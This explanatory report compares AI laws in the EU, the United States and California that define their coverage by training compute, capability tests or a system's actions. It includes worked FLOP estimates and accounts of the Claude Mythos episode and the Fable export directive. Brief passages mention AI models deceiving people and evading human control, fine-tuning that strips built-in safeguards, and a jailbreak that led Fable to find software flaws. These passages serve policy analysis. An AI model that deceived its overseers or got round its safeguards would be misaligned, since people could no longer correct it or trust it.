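# Regulating AI by capability or by action: how laws in the EU, the United States and elsewhere define what they cover

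## How an AI law decides what it covers

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) require some developers and users of AI to test their products, document them, report accidents or pay for damage. These laws do not cover all AI software equally, so each needs a rule for who must comply with what. A trigger is the fact that brings a model, a system or a company under a duty. In the European Union's AI Act, a regulation published in July 2024, one trigger is the amount of computation used to train a model, and another is the job a company sells a system to do. American lawmakers have used both kinds of trigger and a few others.

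Many triggers are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and places heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. Older fields of law use many thresholds. Some apply to companies, such as the rule that US banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important. Others apply to products, such as the limit of 100 parts per million of lead in the accessible parts of a children's product. Lawmakers regulating AI have more things to set thresholds for, because an AI product comes in layers that different companies may supply.

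### What a duty can attach to

The innermost layer is the model, the trained network before anyone builds it into a product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining it as the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models plus an interface and whatever else makes them usable, such as the standing instructions a company writes, a database to search, filters and tools. The difference matters for any rule about actions, because the capacity to act, Sun and colleagues write, resides in the system. For example, a model that plays a video game produces a probability for each possible move, and other software makes the move. A Chinese court made the same distinction in the AlienChat case. It convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene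 material and blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model, because parts of the application had led the model to produce it.

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "model" on its own. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can integrate into many products. The Act also distinguishes the provider, who develops a model or system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses a system in professional work. American laws more often use the term "developer", meaning the company that trains the model.

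A law can also place duties on a company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favour this for the largest developers because some dangers do not come from any one model. For example, a foreign adversary might steal a developer's poorly guarded training secret and use it to build powerful models of its own. Rules about how the developer handles its models would not address this risk.

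A use is the purpose a system serves, such as ranking job applicants. The AI Act takes a system's "intended purpose" from what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so the system is classified before any customer switches it on. An action is something the system does or has permission to do, such as sending a payment or deleting a file.

Rules on use and rules on conduct can treat the same event in opposite ways. Dean Ball showed this in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a May 2024 essay for the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball wrote it on the day OpenAI demonstrated a model that could guess a person's emotional state through a phone camera. The AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but a person who reads a colleague's face breaks no law. Ball would regulate conduct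 rather than the tool, arguing that fraud is fraud regardless of the technology. The comparison with the colleague is weaker than it looks, since an employer could run such software on every employee all day, which no colleague can do. A commenter on the essay accepted the distinction but called conduct rules "tangential" to the separate problem of identifying which laboratories need oversight.

### Capability tiers and action tiers

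Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre for foundation models (large general-purpose models), observed that governments often sort a varied market into tiers, with requirements that increase from one tier to the next. Most tiers in AI law are of two kinds.

A *capability tier* is a legal category that a model falls into because of what it could do. A regulator may test for this directly or infer it from a proxy, usually training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An *action tier* is a legal category that a system falls into because of the task it performs, the actions it is allowed to take or the conduct it engages in. Neither phrase is a statutory term.

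Existing laws use a mix of capability and action to define what they cover. The EU's AI Act has a capability tier for general-purpose models and an action tier for systems with certain purposes. In the capability tier, the European Commission may also consider a model's reach, and a model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact, even though a widely sold model may not be especially capable. In the United States, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn in *Beyond FLOPs*, California and New York define the models in their safety laws by compute, while coverage under Colorado's 2024 act depended on whether a system makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs or housing. A company's revenue measures neither capability nor action, but lawmakers add it as a further condition, usually to spare small firms.

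### Duties before harm and duties after it

Some duties apply before anything has gone wrong, such as testing a model, writing a safety plan or documenting training data. Others apply afterwards, such as reporting an accident, compensating a victim or answering to a prosecutor. Laws can attach either kind of duty to a capability tier or an action tier. A tool that ranks job applicants falls into an action tier because of its purpose, and from December 2027, when the relevant part of the AI Act starts to apply, its provider will have to meet requirements before selling it. The provider of a model in the Act's top capability tier has to report serious incidents.

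The choice of trigger does limit how early a developer can know that a law applies, though. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can get test results only once there is a model, and learns about effects on the public only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a legislature can hardly expect special care with training data from a developer who discovers after release that the rules applied.

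A regulator who defines an incident by its outcome, such as a death or damage to property, does not have to list every possible cause in advance, but the resulting duties apply only after the damage has happened. A rule that applies only once customers use a model also comes too late for a problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe: a tendency to deceive people may arise during training, and the customers who later use the model will generally be unable to detect it.

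### One developer, two models, six products

An invented company makes the differences easier to see. It earns $300 million a year and has trained two models. Model L took 4×10^25 FLOP to train and model S took 3×10^24, about a thirteenth as much, yet the two score alike on tests. Such a pair is plausible. In distillation, for example, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and can obtain powerful capabilities for a fraction of the compute. The company sells each model in three forms:

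- a writing assistant;
- a tool that ranks job applicants for employers;
- an agent, meaning a system that plans and carries out several steps through tools with limited human direction, which holds administrator credentials on the customer's computers and can spend from a payment account.

A capability tier based on compute covers L but not S if the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU, and covers neither at 10^26, the usual American figure. Either way, the test ignores the models' equal scores and does not distinguish an assistant that drafts letters from an agent that can empty an account. A capability tier based on test results treats L and S alike, as their scores warrant, but still does not distinguish the assistant from the agent. An action tier based on purpose covers both hiring tools, whichever model they use, but may leave out the agents if customers buy them for general office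 work. One based on permissions covers the agents but omits the hiring tools, which move no money and delete no files but can keep an applicant from getting a job. A rule on harmful conduct can apply to any of the six products, but only after that product has done something harmful. A tier based on the purpose of a product on sale does not apply to L and S at all while they are unreleased on the company's servers, where a thief could copy them.

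The company's $300 million in revenue would matter only under a law with a revenue condition. California's SB 53 of 2025, for example, applies its heavier duties only to developers that earn more than $500 million.

The hiring tools also show why testing the model alone can be a mistake. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that unfairness emerges from the interaction of models, data pipelines, institutional processes and human oversight, and that rules on fairness should therefore cover systems. Suppose two employers buy the same tool, which uses model S. The first has a recruiter read every application and treats the ranking as a suggestion, while the second interviews only the top ten. An applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks fiftieth still has a chance with the first employer but not with the second.

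Classifying AI by setting is also difficult for general-purpose systems, which do not fit easily into one category. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that categories by sector, as in British policy, or by level of risk, as in the AI Act, can speed up decisions about what a rule should cover. But a regulator who assigns a general-purpose system to a single sector or calls it low-risk may overlook its other uses. Model L, for example, serves as office software, recruitment software and a system administrator.

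### From the Commission's proposal to the California veto, 2021–2024

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI by its uses. It banned some practices, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses and required transparency in certain others. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Commission expected no more than 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications to count as high-risk. The Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as those trained to classify images or text. Under the proposal, a firm that only supplied a pre-trained model had to do little more than cooperate with whoever built the final system.

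General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, because a firm that makes one need not choose a use. The national governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, at first excluded them. In 2022 the Council moved to extend some of the high-risk requirements to these models, but only where they might serve high-risk uses. Kutterer points out that a provider could avoid the requirements by ruling out such uses in its terms. The Council adopted its position on 6 December, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the chatbot's popularity surprised EU legislators. In June 2023 the European Parliament responded with a position that set requirements for foundation models themselves.

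The political agreement of 8 December 2023 kept the rules on uses and added rules for general-purpose models. All providers of these models must supply technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find and protect the models against theft and attack. Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve. The Act also presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have high-impact capabilities, and that threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it.

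A briefing by the European Parliament's research service on the Act's timetable, last updated in October 2026, says the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. "Risk" is shorthand here, since the Act classes a system as high-risk because of its purpose or its role in a regulated product. Both schemes apply to the invented company. L and S are general-purpose models, so the company owes the basic documentation and copyright duties for each. L is also above 10^25 FLOP, so the company has further duties for systemic risk unless it can show that L does not present such risk. The rules for high-risk systems also apply to both hiring tools, whichever model they use.

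In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 combined a capability-based definition with a compute threshold. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly applicable model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that could do these things met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse.

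The reporting duty applied whether or not anyone had measured those abilities. Until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. L and S are both below the general threshold, but S would exceed the biological threshold by a factor of thirty if its developer had trained it mostly on genetic data. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service records in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

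California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, used the same compute figure. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that compute cost at least $100 million. Before any harm occurred, developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and remain able to turn off models under their control, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have sought damages if a developer failed to take reasonable care and a "critical harm" followed, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

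Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* frames the debate as a choice between a threshold of cost and computation and an evaluation of "the system's actual risks". Newsom made two objections, which call for different changes. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. A better measure of capability than compute would meet that objection. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, so that strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. An action tier would meet this second objection, but one based on purpose would do little about a small model sold for harmless work that a buyer could use to make weapons. Newsom agreed with State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that California could not wait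 for a major catastrophe before acting.

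## Counting training compute

California's SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act both depend on the developer to supply the number of operations it used to train a model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical means of checking such figures. Developers usually estimate the number rather than count it.

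### Two ways to estimate it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One starts from the model's design and the amount of text it learns from, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). For a large dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. D includes repeated text each time the model processes it. One model in the Commission's examples went through 61 billion tokens 164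 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second, and U the share of that peak the chips reach. The Commission applies the formula to an image model whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and utilisation of 50 per cent, the result is about 1.1×10^23 FLOP. The 50 per cent is an assumption. At 35 per cent, the same chip-hours give 7.6×10^22 FLOP, which is below the lowest threshold the Commission uses.

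Two well-known models show what the first formula measures. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists the same figure. That figure is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under the American threshold of 10^26.

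DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is larger in total, with 671 billion parameters. But it is a mixture-of-experts model: much of the network consists of separate blocks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Any one token therefore uses about 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

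That is a third of the EU threshold. The formula should not include all 671 billion parameters, because the experts that are idle for a given token take up memory but do no arithmetic. Including them would give 6×10^25, six times the threshold. The Commission offers the formula with total parameters only for dense models. Its general rule is to multiply the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass, which excludes idle parameters.

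A developer may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30 per cent of the estimate it reports. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. The margin does not affect whether Llama or DeepSeek-V3 exceeds the threshold, but if a developer estimates 9×10^24 operations, the actual total could be above the threshold and still within the permitted error.

### The EU's thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25

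The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no measurable threshold, so the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text. These criteria are only an indicator, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. An unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if its training took less than 10^23 FLOP.

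The Commission based the threshold on a recital in the Act, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters should count as general. It estimated the compute of eight models, most of them with between 600 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and found a range from 7.5×10^22 to 6.5×10^23. The largest model, with 3.8 billion parameters, was the only one below the threshold. The smallest was above it because its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, eleven times as many as the largest. The Commission preferred compute to a parameter count because compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number.

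A provider can contest the Act's presumption that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. For the lower threshold, developers count only operations that directly update the model's parameters, but the 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute, which the Commission interprets as all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

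| Counts toward the cumulative total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other step that updates the parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Training a parent model for distillation, where the new model learns from the parent's outputs |

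Exploratory research is also exempt, as is training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the main model's answers. But a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100, including the 90 it discarded.

Because companies reserve computing power well before a large training run, the Commission expects an estimate before the run starts. If the estimate is over 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. The invented company from the previous section would report L, at 4×10^25, before training it. It would not report S, at 3×10^24, but would have to keep a running total of its training compute, since the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. Another 7×10^24 FLOP of the company's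 own fine-tuning would bring S to the threshold.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they had already released. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The counting rules are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could read it differently.

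### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies adapt a model that another company trained. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. By that measure, a customer would become a provider by using more than 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune S, or more than 1.3×10^25 FLOP to fine-tune L.

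The limit is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute. With ordinary fine-tuning, which updates the whole model, a third of the compute means roughly a third as many tokens as in the original training. For DeepSeek-V3 that is about 5 trillion tokens. The Commission concedes that few modifications are this large today and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. A modifier who reaches the limit has to document only the changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties for such models.

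If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3×10^24 FLOP if the original posed systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 if it did not. A customer who could not find out how much compute went into S would face a limit thirty times lower than one who could. A developer that keeps its training figures secret may therefore leave its customers with more legal risk.

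However, compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's risk. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, and a modifier who does this with a few thousand examples uses far less than a third of the original training compute. If two companies modify a model in turn, each using 30 per cent of the original compute, both also stay below the indicator. The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could still treat such a company as a provider, but the company could not predict this from the compute indicator.

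The final version of California's SB 1047 also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, that is close to the EU's threshold of one third of the original model's compute. The two rules diverge for larger models because the EU's threshold rises with the original model's compute, while California's would have stayed fixed.

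### The American threshold and the number of models above each line

The usual American threshold of 10^26 operations, which California's SB 53 also uses, is ten times the EU's. Biden's order counted both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs grow from the EU's threshold to the American one in about 17 months.

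Epoch has published a list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It named 22 more that it believed were below that threshold but could not rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the number today is certainly higher. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5×10^26, an estimate Epoch labels speculative. In an undated summary, Epoch adds xAI's Grok 4, which it calls the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23, the lowest threshold. Epoch selected these by compute alone, so some may be too specialised to count as general-purpose under the Commission's indicator.

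| Training compute | Legal use | Models above it, by Epoch's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model | At least 324 (May 2025) |
| 10^25 FLOP | AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | 33, with 22 uncertain (mid-2025) |
| 10^26 operations | Biden's order, SB 1047, SB 53 | 2 of those 33, plus Grok 4 |

Outsiders cannot make these counts precise. Epoch gives a high-precision estimate for only nine of the 33 models, and for eight it gives no figure, only reasons to think the model is over the threshold. Many developers do not publish their parameter counts or training data. In those cases Epoch often infers compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model that took 7.9×10^24 FLOP to train,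 at 1.5×10^25, wrongly placing it above the EU threshold. In Epoch's wider database, even the records it labels "Confident" may be off by a factor of three.

 

Epoch allows for an error of up to a factor of ten in compute estimates it marks "Likely" and a factor of thirty in those it marks "Speculative". A developer should be able to estimate far more accurately from its own records, so the Commission can ask for a margin of error of 30 per cent.

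Forecasts agree that the number of models above the compute thresholds will rise quickly. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It projected the size of the largest training run each year and assumed that other models would be spread out below it much as they had been since 2010. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment levels off and 528 if investment booms and spreads to more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) draws on the same database and forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. A regulator would therefore need either many more staff or a higher threshold.

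### The case for compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is currently the most suitable metric for finding general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, though few defenders of compute thresholds claim that it measures danger. In their scheme, crossing the threshold triggers a notification, then evaluations and risk assessments, whose results help determine which safeguards the developer needs. Pistillo and colleagues likewise describe the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

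The argument for using training compute is partly practical. Developers can estimate compute early. Training a leading model also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities, individual researchers and most small companies without a specific exemption.

The rest of the argument depends on compute tracking capability. Epoch's estimates of training compute from benchmark scores give a rough idea of how well it does. They were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is small when models differ in compute by factors of ten or a hundred. But Epoch calibrated the method on models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older models would have distorted the results. And DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0×10^24 FLOP to train, scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much. Compute is therefore a fairly good indicator of large differences in capability among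 models of the same period, but it is much less reliable for models near the threshold or from unusually efficient developers.

Another advantage of compute, according to Pistillo and colleagues, is that others can verify it after training. Cloud companies' billing records could be used for this, because they already include chip-hours, which are N × L in the hardware formula. Ansari rates such records as usable for monitoring today. However, they do not cover a developer's own data centres, and no single cloud company can see what a customer runs elsewhere. A regulator who can demand the records can feasibly verify compute, but so far regulators have relied on what developers tell them.

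### Algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch reports that existing estimates of the rate range from a 1.8-fold to a 5.3-fold reduction in required compute each year. Matching a 10^25-FLOP model with only 10^24 FLOP takes about four years at the slower rate and less than a year and a half at the faster one.

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold of 10^25 therefore covers more and more models that are not among the most advanced. It also misses models with abilities that once required far more compute. Which of these is the bigger problem depends on what the threshold is for. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a small model that has only now caught up with the leaders of 2023 is not a concern by that standard. But if such a model is competent enough to help someone make a pathogen,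 it can do so whether or not better models exist.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should update the thresholds and add other metrics as the technology changes. Even if efficiency improves quickly, the largest models are still worth watching. Their developers can use the same improvements, so a new ability will usually appear first in a model above the threshold. Regulators then have about four years at the slow rate of progress, or less than 17 months at the fast one, to study the ability before it reaches models with a tenth of the compute.

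### Distillation and reuse

When one model is distilled from another, the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent model. S could therefore learn from L, match its scores and still avoid the duties for systemic risk. The Commission does count the compute used to generate private training data, which narrows the exemption.

Suppose a dense model with 405 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion to train a small model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because it requires no backward pass, so generating all 10 trillion takes 8.1×10^24 FLOP. If training the small model takes another 3×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25, just over the EU threshold. If the large model had generated only a trillion tokens and the developer had kept them all, the total would be 3.8×10^24. A developer that buys the outputs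 of another company's closed model may not know how many parameters that model has, in which case it cannot do this calculation with any confidence.

Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, identify four ways to get a highly capable model while staying below a training compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model into a larger one, or use more compute when the model runs. The Commission's rules address much of the reuse and expansion, because the new model's total includes the compute used to produce any parameters that a developer merges or starts from. The rules do not count the extra compute used when the model runs.

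### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns to favour whatever scored well. Developers use it after pre-training, and the formula 6 × P × D leaves out the compute it uses if D includes only the pre-training text. Interest in such methods grew as doubts spread about making pre-training ever larger. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, reinforced these doubts inside AI companies.

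The Commission's list does not name reinforcement learning, but its general rule covers it. Compute used to update the model's parameters counts. Compute used to generate the model's attempts, including failed ones, should also count under the rule on private synthetic data. Compute used to train a separate reward model does not count. A model that took 8×10^24 FLOP in pre-training and 3×10^24 in reinforcement learning is therefore over the threshold. A developer may decide on reinforcement learning late, which would delay the early warning that makes compute an attractive measure.

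Compute used at run time is harder to account for. A model can often do better on a problem if it writes out a long chain of reasoning, or makes many attempts and picks the best. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. The figures are only illustrative, but Ansari is right that neither the EU threshold nor Biden's order addresses run-time compute. Hooker, a critic whom Ansari cites, goes further and argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to support any threshold.

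Adding run-time compute to the total would not help much, because each use takes so little that one person asking one dangerous question would never come close to any threshold of this kind. A model with 37 billion active parameters performs about 7×10^15 operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning, and it would take more than a billion such answers to reach 10^25 operations.

The more promising reply is that run-time compute should be considered in the evaluation that follows the filter. An evaluator can give the model plenty of time, many attempts and good tools, and see what it can do. Ansari, too, would keep training thresholds as a preliminary screen.

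When a compute threshold decides which models are evaluated, the evaluation can correct the mistake of including a harmless model, with some loss of time and money for the developer, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never be evaluated. ESM3, a protein model, is a possible example. Its training took about 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU threshold but ten times the separate limit that Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway because of properties that its compute does not reveal.

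## Testing what a model can do

The Commission could designate ESM3 for the AI Act's top tier because the legal standard for that tier is what a model can do. Training compute only creates a presumption that a model meets the standard.

### How a model enters the EU's top tier

The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official page with the text as of 27 July 2026, gives two conditions. A general-purpose model that meets either one counts as having systemic risk:

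- under Article 51(1)(a), the model has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks";
- under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

The article sets a number only for compute, and specifies no benchmark or score for deciding whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. The Commission can add benchmarks by further legislation. Until it does, a developer whose model is below the compute threshold has to judge for itself whether the model's test results meet that standard.

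Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets condition (a), or once the provider learns that it will, whatever the model's training compute. If the invented company found that S performed as well as the most advanced models, it would have to report S too. If the company didn't report S, the Commission could designate the model after finding out.

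The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), the panel has 60 independent experts. They serve renewable two-year terms, and at most three can be nationals of any one country. The European Commission lists capability evaluation, offensive cyber risks and compute measurement among their fields. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. Because an alert can have serious consequences for a provider, the implementing rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority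 of the panel to send one. An alert gives the Commission grounds to investigate, but the Commission decides whether to designate the model.

In deciding, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces.

| Annex XIII criteria | What they measure |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters; (b) quality or size of the training data; (c) training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | What went into the model |
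| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | What material the model handles |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools | What the model can do |
| (f) Reach among businesses; (g) number of registered end-users | How widely people use it |

Only one of the annex's seven criteria, (e), concerns test results. It also covers a model's access to tools, which depends on the software that someone builds around the model. The annex does not weight the criteria, so the Commission could rely mainly on a model's reach.

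Criterion (d) mentions biological sequences, which helps the case for designating ESM3. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* bases its argument on the help the model could give at certain stages of making a biological weapon. The Commission would also have to find that ESM3's impact is equivalent to that of the leading general-purpose models, which is harder because a protein model cannot do most of what they do.

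A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### Rebutting the compute presumption

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue in its notification to the Commission that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

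The company might try this for L. Scores far below those of the leading models would be evidence that L lacks high-impact capabilities. But this may not be the argument the Act provides for, since Article 52 describes a model that meets condition (a) and still presents no systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) similarly reads Article 51 as requiring both high-impact capabilities and systemic risk as Article 3 defines it.

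The two-part reading fits the articles better, because if high-impact capabilities always established systemic risk, a provider could never win the argument that Article 52 allows it to make. Recital 111 conflicts with this reading, since it would treat any model with such capabilities as presenting systemic risk, but recitals help interpret a law and do not override its articles. Under the two-part reading, L's provider could contest either the capability or the risk.

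Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's pages on the two articles don't mention any designated model or successful rebuttal, so a provider can't find a precedent there for what counts as a "sufficiently substantiated" argument.

### The classified American test

The American capability test grew out of one model, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model can find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not intended to make a hacking tool. The company delayed the model's release and gave a preview to 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

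President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

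The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still under development meets the definition. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer helps choose. The public may have to wait longer than that. An earlier draft had set 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing, saying that nothing should get in the way of America's lead over China.

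A developer can refuse to give the government access to its model but cannot refuse the classification, as Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, has pointed out. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn that its model has the label. The label does not impose any duty by itself. Under the order, the government uses it mainly to decide which models it would like to see early and which ones it might help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain for their own defence.

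Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This prevents agencies from citing the section as authority for a licence, but does not change their powers under other laws. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the provision more broadly, as a prohibition on mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used one of those other powers to issue an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details. The company understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that led Fable to identify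 software flaws. It objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored access to Fable at the end of June.

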